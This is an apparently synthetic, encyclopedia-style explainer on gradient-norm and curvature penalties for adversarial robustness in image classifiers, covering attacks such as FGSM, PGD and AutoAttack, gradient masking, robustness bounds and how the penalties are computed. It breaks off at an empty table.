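# Gradient-norm and curvature regularisation for adversarial robustness, and how it can produce gradient masking

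## What are input gradients, curvature and gradient masking?

Gradient-norm regularisation and curvature regularisation are methods of training a classifier so that small malicious changes to its input do less harm. In most of the research, the classifier is a neural network that sorts images into classes. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Both methods add a penalty to that loss. A gradient-norm penalty grows with how steeply the loss changes as the input changes, and a curvature penalty grows with how fast that steepness changes. The penalty strength, λ, is the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

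Researchers usually test such a network by attacking it, and the standard attacks follow the same slopes that the penalty flattens. If the network does well, harmful changes to the input may have become rarer, or they may be as common as before, but the attack can no longer find them. The second case is called gradient masking, and it is why claims for these penalties need close reading.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

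An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define it as an altered image x′ that is a small distance from the original x and that the network assigns to a class other than the true class of x.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single input value moves. The ℓ2 norm is the change's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared movements. A standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. An 8-bit file stores each value at one of 256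 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible step is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. *MemLoss* (2025), a recent proposal for training robust networks, still reports its results in this setting.

Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that is common for the same images. Robustness in one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness in the other. The threat model specifies the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. Unless stated otherwise, the threat model below is white-box, meaning that the attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights.

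Changing each input value by at most eight levels out of 256 can fool a model because the effects of many small changes add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an argument for this that needs only a linear model. Let the model's score be the sum of n input values, each multiplied by a weight, and let m be the average absolute value of the weights. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. For a fixed ε and m, this change grows in proportion to n. With 3,072 values and an ε of 8/255, the score changes by about 96m, although each value contributes only about 3% of the size of its weight.

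### Slope and curvature of the loss

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. On CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value. (Training uses a different gradient, the one with respect to the weights.) Input curvature is the rate at which the input gradient changes as the input moves, and the Hessian, a 3,072 by 3,072 table of second derivatives, describes it. Writing g for the input gradient and H for the Hessian, the loss after a small change δ is approximately

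$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

The first-order term, $g^{\top}\delta$, is what a straight-line extrapolation predicts. The second-order term corrects it for bending.

A one-dimensional example shows how these quantities relate to the loss at nearby inputs. It uses a two-class classifier and the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The classifier is wrong when that probability is below one half, which means the loss is above 0.69. We start from an input with a loss of 0.1 and move in one direction, with t = 0 at the input and t = 1 at the edge of the budget.

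| Loss curve | Slope at t = 0 | Curvature at t = 0 | Highest loss up to t = 1 | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep straight line | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Shallow straight line | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | No |
| Shallow start, bending upwards | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Very steep start, bending downwards | 2 | −4 | 0.6 | No |
| Flat, with a jump at t = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |

For the two straight lines, the slope determines whether the loss crosses the threshold, and flattening the line removes the adversarial example. The upward-bending curve starts with the same slope as the harmless line but still crosses the threshold. The downward-bending curve has by far the steepest start, but its loss peaks at 0.6 halfway out and returns to 0.1 at the edge. The flat curve with a jump has exactly zero slope and curvature at the input, so measuring them there can't detect the adversarial example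 just past the halfway mark.

Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that real networks behave almost linearly near their inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputed this after tracing networks exactly along chosen lines. Those networks consist of many linear pieces, and a line in the direction of a gradient-based attack crossed significantly more pieces than a line in a random direction. The slope at the input is therefore least dependable in the directions where an attacker wants to use it. However, crossing many pieces does not prove that the slope changes much from one to the next, and attacks built on the linear assumption often work.

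### Attacks, adversarial training and robust accuracy

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes a single step. It computes the input gradient once and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),$$

where y is the correct class. If the model is a logistic regression, this is the most damaging change that an ℓ∞ budget allows. For a deep network it is an extrapolation from one point.

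Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it can follow a curved loss surface, which FGSM cannot do. It usually starts at a random point inside the allowed region around the original input. Whenever a step leaves that region, PGD moves the point back to the nearest allowed one.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD for defence as well. They wrote robust training as a min-max problem:

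$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst allowed change to each training input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those changed inputs. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training runs an attack against the current network at each stage and trains on the changed inputs that the attack produces. Researchers use adversarial training as the standard for judging gradient and curvature penalties.

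Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit on perturbation size. In 2017 the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry's group scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM at 8/255, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The figure depends on both the attack and the network, and a better attack can only lower it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, pointed out that an attack gives an upper bound on the size of change needed to fool a network, whereas a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

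To make such figures comparable, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and the other follows the gradient of a margin loss. This margin loss is the gap between the correct class's score and another class's, divided by a further difference between scores so that multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, uses the gradients of the scores to look for the smallest change that moves the input into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, based only on the network's output scores. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four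 attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without a random component, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower than the original papers had reported. An adversarially trained network from Mądry's group lost only three points, from 47% to 44%. AutoAttack is a minimum standard and can itself miss adversarial examples. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a CIFAR-10 defence that kept 61.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only about 11% under attacks fitted to it. That defence adds random noise to its inputs and combines predictions from several layers in an unusual way, which an ordinary network with a training penalty does not do.

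### What gradient masking means

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. The classifier's output is constant over patches of the input space, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Yet adversarial examples made on a smooth model trained to imitate it often fool it.

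They then widened the term to models that are robust only to very small changes, including networks trained by defensive distillation, an early defence. In one experiment they trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.4. FGSM applied directly to the network succeeded on 43% of inputs. Examples made on a substitute, a second network trained to copy the first one's predictions, succeeded on 71%. An attacker therefore did better without access to the network's gradients than with it, which should not happen if the gradients are useful.

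This wider definition is too strict. It makes every gradient-norm penalty suspect, because a gradient measures the response to infinitesimally small changes. But the robustness is real if the slope is small at every point within the budget, and not only where it was measured, because the loss then cannot climb far.

Athalye and his co-authors introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design makes the gradients useless. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. They treated networks that *learn* to break gradient-based attacks, without being designed to, as a separate case. Later papers often use masking and obfuscation as synonyms, but the distinction is useful here because a training penalty adds no random step or non-differentiable operation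 to the finished classifier, so any masking it causes must be learned.

Gradients can fail an attacker in three ways, the first of which is by vanishing. Goodfellow's example is a staircase function that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before it reaches an ordinary, vulnerable network. The picture hardly changes and the network is as easy to fool as before, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Replacing each jump with a narrow ramp barely helps. If the ramps are a fifth as wide as the steps, the slope is still zero at four in five random points. Saturation has a similar effect without any added function. When the probability of the correct class is very close to 1, the cross-entropy loss is almost flat, and the computer may round its gradient to exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in networks that were trained on voting data and not designed to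 hide their gradients. Their outputs were often exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other.

Gradients can also be missing or incorrect if the classifier includes a non-differentiable step, and they change each time they are computed if the classifier adds random noise.

The gradient can also be accurate at the input but uninformative a short distance away, as with the downward-bending curve in the table. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reported this in networks trained on single-step attacks. The loss bent sharply around the data points, so one-step attacks landed on points that did little damage, even though more damaging points lay within the budget. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255. It classified 77% of pictures correctly under FGSM at 8/255, better than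 its 71% on unaltered pictures, but 0% under PGD. Gomes expected such networks to have unusually *large* input gradients, so a small gradient is neither necessary for masking nor proof of it.

A training penalty could plausibly cause the first and the last of these failures. It rewards small gradients directly, and a network can make the gradient of its loss small by becoming extremely confident. If the penalty is applied only at the training inputs, the network can also be flat there and steep a little further out. A curvature penalty is meant to prevent this steepness, but it can act only over the distance at which it measures curvature. Wrong or noisy gradients are less likely, apart from rounding errors, because the network remains differentiable and has no randomness. Gomes called penalties on the derivatives of a network's outputs "prime candidates" for an investigation of masking because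 they minimise gradients directly, though this isn't evidence that they cause masking.

A stronger penalty does not necessarily mask gradients more. Masking may depend as much on whether the penalty applies to slope or curvature, the points at which these are measured, the loss being differentiated and the network's activation function. For each regularised network, we need to determine when a smaller measured gradient means that no adversarial example is nearby and when it means only that one is harder to find.

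## Why should a smaller input gradient make a classifier more robust?

The argument for gradient penalties drops the curvature term from the expansion of the loss. For a small change δ this leaves the straight-line approximation $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta$, where g is the input gradient. An attacker wants to make $g^{\top}\delta$ as large as the budget allows. Under an ℓ∞ budget the best choice is the FGSM step. Input value i then adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss, and the total is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is the ℓ1 norm of g. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker has a fixed length to spend and does best by moving straight along g, which raises the loss by ε times the ℓ2 norm of g. For any norm,

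$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[L(x)+g^{\top}\delta\big] = L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_* .$$

The quantity $\|g\|_*$ is the dual norm of g, the largest value that $g^{\top}\delta$ can take when δ has size 1.

If each of the 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.01 in absolute value, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 30.7, and the predicted rise in the loss at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 0.96. The ℓ2 norm is only 0.55, and the predicted rise at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 0.28. If the loss starts at 0.1, the ℓ∞ attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 35%, while the ℓ2 attack leaves it near 69%. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 8/255 typically changes the loss by only about 0.017, because most of the effects cancel.

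The obvious way to train against such an attacker is to minimise $L+\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, which is ordinary training plus a gradient-norm penalty of strength ε. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) connects this penalty to single-step adversarial training. Suppose each training step averages the loss on the original input and the loss on a one-step attack of size ε. Substituting the straight-line approximation for the attacked loss gives $L+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_*$. Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM inputs is therefore equivalent, to first order, to training with an ℓ1 gradient penalty with λ = ε/2. The equivalence holds only for small ε, because adversarial training uses the true loss at the attacked point, which can differ from the penalty's straight-line approximation when ε is larger.

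Experiments from 2018 compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with gradient penalties, one-step attacks or PGD, each at several strengths. When each network's vulnerability to PGD was plotted against its average gradient norm, the points lay close to a single curve whatever the training method. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradients were also almost proportional, so penalising one reduced the other. But the attacker's budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, less than a sixth of 8/255, so the results are good evidence that gradient size is the main factor in vulnerability at very small budgets, but little evidence about larger ones.

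### Why gradients are large to begin with

In the linear model of Goodfellow and his co-authors, the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average size of the weights stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel's group pointed out that the weights shrink as the number of inputs grows. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with d inputs random weights whose variance is proportional to 1/d. The size of a typical weight is then proportional to 1/√d, and the sum of the absolute values of d such weights grows as √d.

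Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient also grows as √d in a wide class of feedforward networks with ReLU activations, almost regardless of the architecture. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights, that the weights have mean zero and the standard initial variance, and that weights in different layers are independent. Training breaks these assumptions, so the theorem covers only untrained networks. It also excludes networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The gradient result doesn't depend on the perturbation budget ε, but inferring vulnerability from a large gradient again requires ε to be small.

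To test whether the pattern survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, from 32 pixels per side up to 256. The largest images have 64 times as many values, for which the theory predicts gradients with eight times the ℓ1 norm. Gradient norms did grow with √d after training. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and eventually stopped it, but reduced accuracy. Ordinary training therefore leaves gradients large, especially for large images, which is a reason to intervene. The attacks here were smaller still, at 0.08% of the pixel range, so whether a gradient penalty protects a network at 8/255 is a separate question.

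### Random noise leads to a related penalty

A much older result arrives at a gradient penalty without any attacker. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied the practice of adding random noise to the inputs during training. He assumed a squared-error loss and noise with mean zero and variance η² in each input, uncorrelated between inputs. The first-order effect of such noise averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to lower an output as to raise it. What remains is of order η² and has two parts. One contains the squared first derivatives of the network's outputs, and the other contains their second derivatives multiplied by the prediction errors. At the minimum of the loss, a sufficiently flexible network outputs the average target for each input, so the errors average out and the second-derivative part vanishes. Training with noise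 is then equivalent to training without noise and adding

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 ,$$

averaged over the data, where $y_k$ is the network's k-th output. The equivalence requires small noise, a large dataset and a network at its minimum. Bishop obtained a similar penalty for the cross-entropy loss, with each squared derivative divided by $y_k(1-y_k)$.

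Bishop's result equates noise with a Jacobian penalty, a training term on the derivatives of the network's outputs. Later papers sometimes cite it as an equivalence between noise and penalties on the gradient of the loss, which is not quite the same. With squared error and a single output y, the gradient of the loss is the prediction error times the gradient of y. If the network fits its target exactly, the loss gradient is therefore zero however steeply the output changes, but Bishop's penalty still grows with the steepness. His result also concerns average-case noise, which raises the expected loss in proportion to the square of the noise's size, whereas an attack raises the loss, to first order, in proportion to ε.

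### An adversary who moves the whole dataset

Statisticians have derived the same penalty in a third way, using distributionally robust optimisation. Here the adversary replaces the training distribution with a nearby one, and the model must do well on the worst replacement. One measure of "nearby" is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. Its order, p, determines how heavily long moves count.

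García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks*, proved that for p between 2 and infinity the worst average loss within distance ε is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] + \varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q} + O(\varepsilon^2), \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

If p is infinite, the adversary can move each input by at most ε. This is the usual attacker, and the penalty is the average of the dual norms. If p is 2, ε limits the root-mean-square distance over all inputs, so the adversary can move some inputs further than ε by moving others less. For two images with gradient norms of 10 and 50 and an ε of 0.01, the usual attacker raises the average loss by about 0.30. The p = 2 adversary raises it by about 0.36 by moving the image with the larger gradient further.

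This result is again for small ε, and it assumes that the second derivatives of the loss stay below a fixed limit for all inputs and weights. ReLU networks violate that assumption because their slope changes abruptly between linear pieces. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the same gradient term, also with a remainder proportional to the square of the radius. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) gives an upper bound that holds at a finite radius, but its additional terms grow with how quickly the gradient changes from point to point.

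For linear classifiers the correspondence can be exact at any radius. Gao and colleagues showed this for p = 1 with fixed labels and common losses such as the logistic loss. The worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus ε times the steepest slope of the loss function times the dual norm of the weights. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives the same result, with the radius as the penalty strength. The penalty depends on the steepest slope anywhere rather than the slope at the training inputs, because an adversary with p = 1 can use the whole budget to move a few inputs far enough to reach the steep part of the loss. A classifier that is very confident on its training data therefore doesn't get a smaller penalty because the loss is flat there.

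### A cost on the attacker gives the squared norm

Many implementations penalise the square of the gradient norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived this version by replacing the attacker's hard limit with a cost. The attacker may make a change of any size but pays $\|\delta\|^2/2\tau$ for it, so a larger τ means a stronger attacker. Let C be the largest upward curvature of the loss over all inputs. For a change of length r, the loss minus the cost is then at most

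$$L(x) + r\|g\|_* + \tfrac{C}{2}r^2 - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}r^2 .$$

If τ is below 1/C, the cost eventually outweighs the curvature term and the expression has a maximum, at $r=\tau\|g\|_*/(1-\tau C)$. Substituting this length back in gives

$$L(x) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_*^2, \qquad \lambda=\frac{\tau}{1-\tau C}.$$

(The paper omits the factor ½ from the curvature term, but its value of λ is correct only with that factor.) Minimising this expression minimises an upper bound on what the attacker can achieve. The squared penalty acts most strongly on inputs where the gradient is large, because this attacker moves furthest there.

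The proposition holds for attacks of finite size, provided the loss has two continuous derivatives and τ < 1/C. The condition on τ limits what a stronger penalty can do. Solving for the attacker's strength gives τ = λ/(1 + λC). If C is 10, a penalty strength of 0.1 covers attackers up to τ = 0.05, a strength of 1 covers them up to 0.091, and no strength reaches 0.1. Raising λ further helps only if training also lowers the curvature. Finlay and Oberman note that practitioners don't need to know C, since λ absorbs it, but without C they can't tell from λ which attackers the bound covers.

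### What a guarantee requires at a realistic budget

Finlay and Oberman also gave two lower bounds on the change needed to fool a classifier. Both use a threshold $L_0$ below which the classifier is always correct. For cross-entropy, $L_0 = 0.69$ works with any number of classes, because a loss below 0.69 means the correct class has more than half the probability and so must be the most likely one. The loss gap is $L_0-L(x)$.

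Their simpler bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the loss, M, which is the largest dual norm of the input gradient over all possible inputs. The loss can't rise faster than M per unit of distance, so any adversarial change δ satisfies

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{\max\{L_0-L(x),\,0\}}{M}.$$

This bound holds at any perturbation budget and doesn't require a second derivative. But the steepest point anywhere determines M, even if that point is far from any real image, and the bound guaranteed nothing in the paper's own ℓ∞ tests.

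The tighter bound combines the gradient at x with the error of the straight-line approximation:

$$\omega(\varepsilon)=\sup_{x,\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g^{\top}\delta .$$

Within the budget, the loss can't exceed $L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon)$. So there is no adversarial example closer than ε if

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon) \;\le\; L_0 - L(x).$$

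This bound also holds for any ε, provided ω(ε) is known. A large loss gap, a small gradient and a small linearisation error are together sufficient for robustness. The five earlier loss curves illustrate the test. Each starts at a loss of 0.1, so the gap is 0.59, and the budget is 1. For simplicity, the linearisation error for each curve is the error along that curve alone.

| Loss curve | Budget × slope | Linearisation error | Sum | Guaranteed safe? | Adversarial example? |
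|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep straight line | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shallow straight line | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Shallow start, bending upwards | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Very steep start, bending downwards | 2 | 0 | 2 | No | No |
| Flat, with a jump | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No | Yes |

The downward-bending curve is safe but fails the test, so the conditions are sufficient and not necessary.

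A small gradient alone does not show that a classifier is robust. Suppose the loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, so that it is negative exactly when the classifier is right. Dividing every score by ten makes both the gradient and the gap between the loss and zero ten times smaller, but it leaves every prediction, and therefore every adversarial example, unchanged. Finlay and Oberman explain one form of defensive distillation this way, saying that it pushes the output probabilities towards equality and shrinks the gap towards zero.

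With cross-entropy, the opposite change can be even more misleading. Suppose that in a two-class network the correct class leads by 2 points, and that the lead falls by 4 points per unit of distance, so the prediction changes at a distance of 0.5. At the input, the loss is 0.13 and its slope is 0.48. If both scores are multiplied by ten, the prediction still changes at 0.5, but the slope at the input falls to less than one ten-millionth and the loss gap grows from 0.57 to 0.69. Two of the three conditions have improved, and only the linearisation error shows the problem. The straight-line approximation predicts almost no rise in the loss at a distance of 0.5, where the true rise is 0.69.

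In practice, nobody can compute M or ω exactly except for very simple networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated them by sampling and fitting an extreme-value distribution to the largest samples, but they acknowledge that the resulting estimates aren't true guarantees. Sampling can miss the places where a function is steep, as Goodfellow's staircase function, described earlier, shows. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with a gradient penalty, the estimated upper bound on the error at 8/255 was 55.3%, but attacks produced an error of 58.7%.

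### Slopes throughout the neighbourhood

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, avoided the linearisation error by bounding the slope at every point near the input. Let c be the predicted class and $m_j$ its lead over class j, which is the score of c minus the score of j. Choose a radius R, measured in the attack's norm, and let $S_j(R)$ be the steepest slope of that lead within R of x, meaning the largest dual norm of its gradient there. The prediction can't change within a distance of

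$$\alpha(R)=\min\Big\{R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\, m_j(x)/S_j(R)\Big\}.$$

The full guarantee, α, is the largest value of α(R) over all choices of R. The proof tracks the lead of class c over class j along the straight line from x to the changed input. The lead can fall by at most the length of the line times the steepest slope on it. Suppose there is only one other class, the lead over it is 2, and the slope of the lead never exceeds 5 within a radius of 0.5. The input must then move at least 2/5 = 0.4 to lose the lead. This distance is within the radius of 0.5, so 0.4 is guaranteed. The maximum slope might be lower within a smaller radius, but the guarantee could not extend beyond that radius.

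The theorem requires scores with continuous derivatives but does not require ε to be small. For linear classifiers with unbounded inputs, it gives the exact distance to the nearest misclassified point. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves α unchanged because the lead and its slope both grow tenfold, so overconfidence can't increase the guarantee.

The hard part is finding the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. Hein and Andriushchenko derived computable limits on this slope for classifiers built from Gaussian kernels and for networks with one hidden layer, but warned that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers. In their one-layer networks, using the steepest slope near the input instead of the steepest slope anywhere made the guaranteed distance up to eight times larger.

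The theorem requires a small slope throughout a neighbourhood of the input, but the penalty Hein and Andriushchenko derived from it measures the slope only at the training inputs $x_i$, where it averages $\|\nabla f_l(x_i)-\nabla f_m(x_i)\|_2^2$ over all pairs of classes l and m. In a passage on kernel methods, they wrote that penalising higher-order derivatives is irrelevant for robustness. This is true if the slope is small throughout the neighbourhood, because the theorem then needs nothing else. Higher derivatives can matter when a penalty measures the slope only at single points, because they determine how far from each point the slope stays close to its measured value.

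A classifier's input gradient may be larger on new images than on the images it was trained on. In their 2018 experiments, Simon-Gabriel et al. found that gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images, and that the difference increased with image size.

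## How is a gradient penalty computed, and which gradient is penalised?

Training adjusts each weight according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. When the loss includes a gradient-norm penalty, training also requires the derivative of the input gradient's size with respect to each weight. This is a second derivative, because the input gradient is itself a derivative. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun described a way to compute it in 1991 and called it double backpropagation. They wanted to make networks more accurate on new data, and adversarial examples were not yet a concern. When researchers began using gradient penalties against adversarial examples in the mid-2010s, much of the early work was on avoiding the second derivative.

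### Double backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a neural network. A forward pass computes the loss from the input, layer by layer, and a backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back to the weights. The backward pass can also continue to the input, which is how attackers obtain the input gradient. With a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm, one training step works like this:

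1. A forward pass computes the loss L(x).
2. A backward pass computes the input gradient g, and the software records every operation in it.
3. The software adds $\lambda\|g\|_2^2$ to the loss.
4. A second backward pass, through the recorded operations of both earlier passes, computes the derivative of this total with respect to every weight.
5. The optimiser updates the weights.

For a weight θ, the penalty contributes

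$$2\lambda\sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial\theta}.$$

A CIFAR-10 network with ten million weights has about 30 billion of these mixed second derivatives. The fourth step computes only a weighted sum of them for each weight, and computing all the sums together takes roughly as long as an ordinary pass.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports that double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the training time per batch on small image classifiers, while single-step adversarial training roughly tripled it. But double backpropagation keeps a larger record of operations in memory, and software at the time did not support second derivatives for every operation.

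### Finite differences

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, replaced the second derivative with a difference between two first derivatives. Their method, DataGrad, uses the input gradient to choose a direction d, which is sign(g) for an ℓ1 penalty. It then moves the input a distance φ in that direction and compares the weight gradients at the two points. Including the ordinary loss, the weights follow the gradient

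$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\Big)\nabla_\theta L(x)+\frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\,\nabla_\theta L(x+\varphi d),$$

which takes two ordinary forward passes and two ordinary backward passes.

With d = sign(g), the second point is an FGSM example with a budget of φ. If λ is half of φ, DataGrad trains on an equal mix of clean and FGSM inputs, which matches the equivalence that Simon-Gabriel's group later derived. If λ equals φ, it trains only on the FGSM inputs. Lyu and colleagues had proposed this version in 2015. They chose the input change that most increases a linear approximation of the loss, then trained on the true loss at the changed input. They considered this an approximation to a gradient penalty, and Ororbia's group showed that it is DataGrad with particular weights.

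DataGrad approximates a gradient penalty only if φ is small, and in the group's own experiments it often wasn't. They trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their best ordinary classifier had λ = 0.01 and φ = 0.1, so it put 90% of the weight on clean images and 10% on FGSM examples at 0.1, the largest budget they tested. With λ held at 0.01, accuracy on examples made at that budget against an undefended network was 55% for φ = 0.01, 86% for φ = 0.05 and 94% for φ = 0.1. These figures would be about the same if the method approximated a gradient penalty well, so most of the benefit seems to have come from training on sizeable FGSM perturbations. When the attacker used each network's own gradients, a DataGrad network kept 84% accuracy at 0.1 and an undefended one kept 11%, but every attack took a single step.

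Finlay and Oberman used a much smaller step and compared losses instead of weight gradients:

1. Compute the input gradient g and divide it by its length to get a direction, $d=g/\|g\|_2$.
2. Detach d, which means telling the software to treat it as a fixed list of numbers that doesn't depend on the weights.
3. Compute the loss at x + hd, where h is a small distance, and the slope between the two points, $s=\big(L(x+hd)-L(x)\big)/h$.
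4. Add λs² to the loss and run an ordinary backward pass to the weights.

Because d has length 1 and points along the gradient, s is approximately $\|g\|_2$. Although d depends on the weights, detaching it does not change the gradient of $g^{\top}d$ with respect to them, because a small change in the weights can only rotate d, and a small rotation away from g leaves $g^{\top}d$ unchanged to first order. Dividing by the gradient's length also keeps the step at h however steep the loss is, so the error in s is at most ω(h)/h, where ω(h) is the linearisation error over a distance of h.

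Finlay and Oberman considered that error useful. If the loss bends upwards between the two points, s is larger than the true gradient norm, so minimising s also discourages bending. But they set h to 0.01, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move the input fifty times as far. For ℓ∞ attacks they used $d=\mathrm{sign}(g)/\sqrt N$, where N is the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, a step of length h in this direction changes each value by less than a twentieth of one 8-bit level.

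Dividing by √N makes s approximately $\|g\|_1/\sqrt N$, so a reported λ of 1 puts a weight of only 1/3,072 on the squared ℓ1 norm. Penalty strengths from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers scale the penalty in the same way.

Finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network in 2.1 hours normally, 5.2 hours with the penalty and 11 to 12 hours with seven-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the penalty raised training time from 20 hours to about 33. They did not run multi-step adversarial training there because it would have taken too long.

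### Three gradients to penalise

All of these methods penalise the gradient of the loss. A classifier computes its loss in two stages, and the penalty can instead apply to the first stage. The network gives each of K classes a score $z_k$, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If c is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-\log p_c=-z_c+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

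Its derivative with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k-y_k$, where the label $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

$$g=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

Each class's score gradient is multiplied by the difference between its predicted probability and its label. These differences all approach zero as the network becomes confident in the correct class.

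A Jacobian penalty leaves this factor out. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every input value, and Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries:

$$\|J\|_F^2=\sum_k\|\nabla_x z_k\|_2^2 .$$

Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty uses the differences between score gradients, $\sum_{j,k}\|\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_k\|_2^2$. It also has no probability factor.

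A model with two classes and one input value shows how the three penalties differ. In this example, the correct class's score rises by 3 per unit of input and the other class's score falls by 1.

| Case | Squared loss gradient | Squared Jacobian norm | Class-difference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
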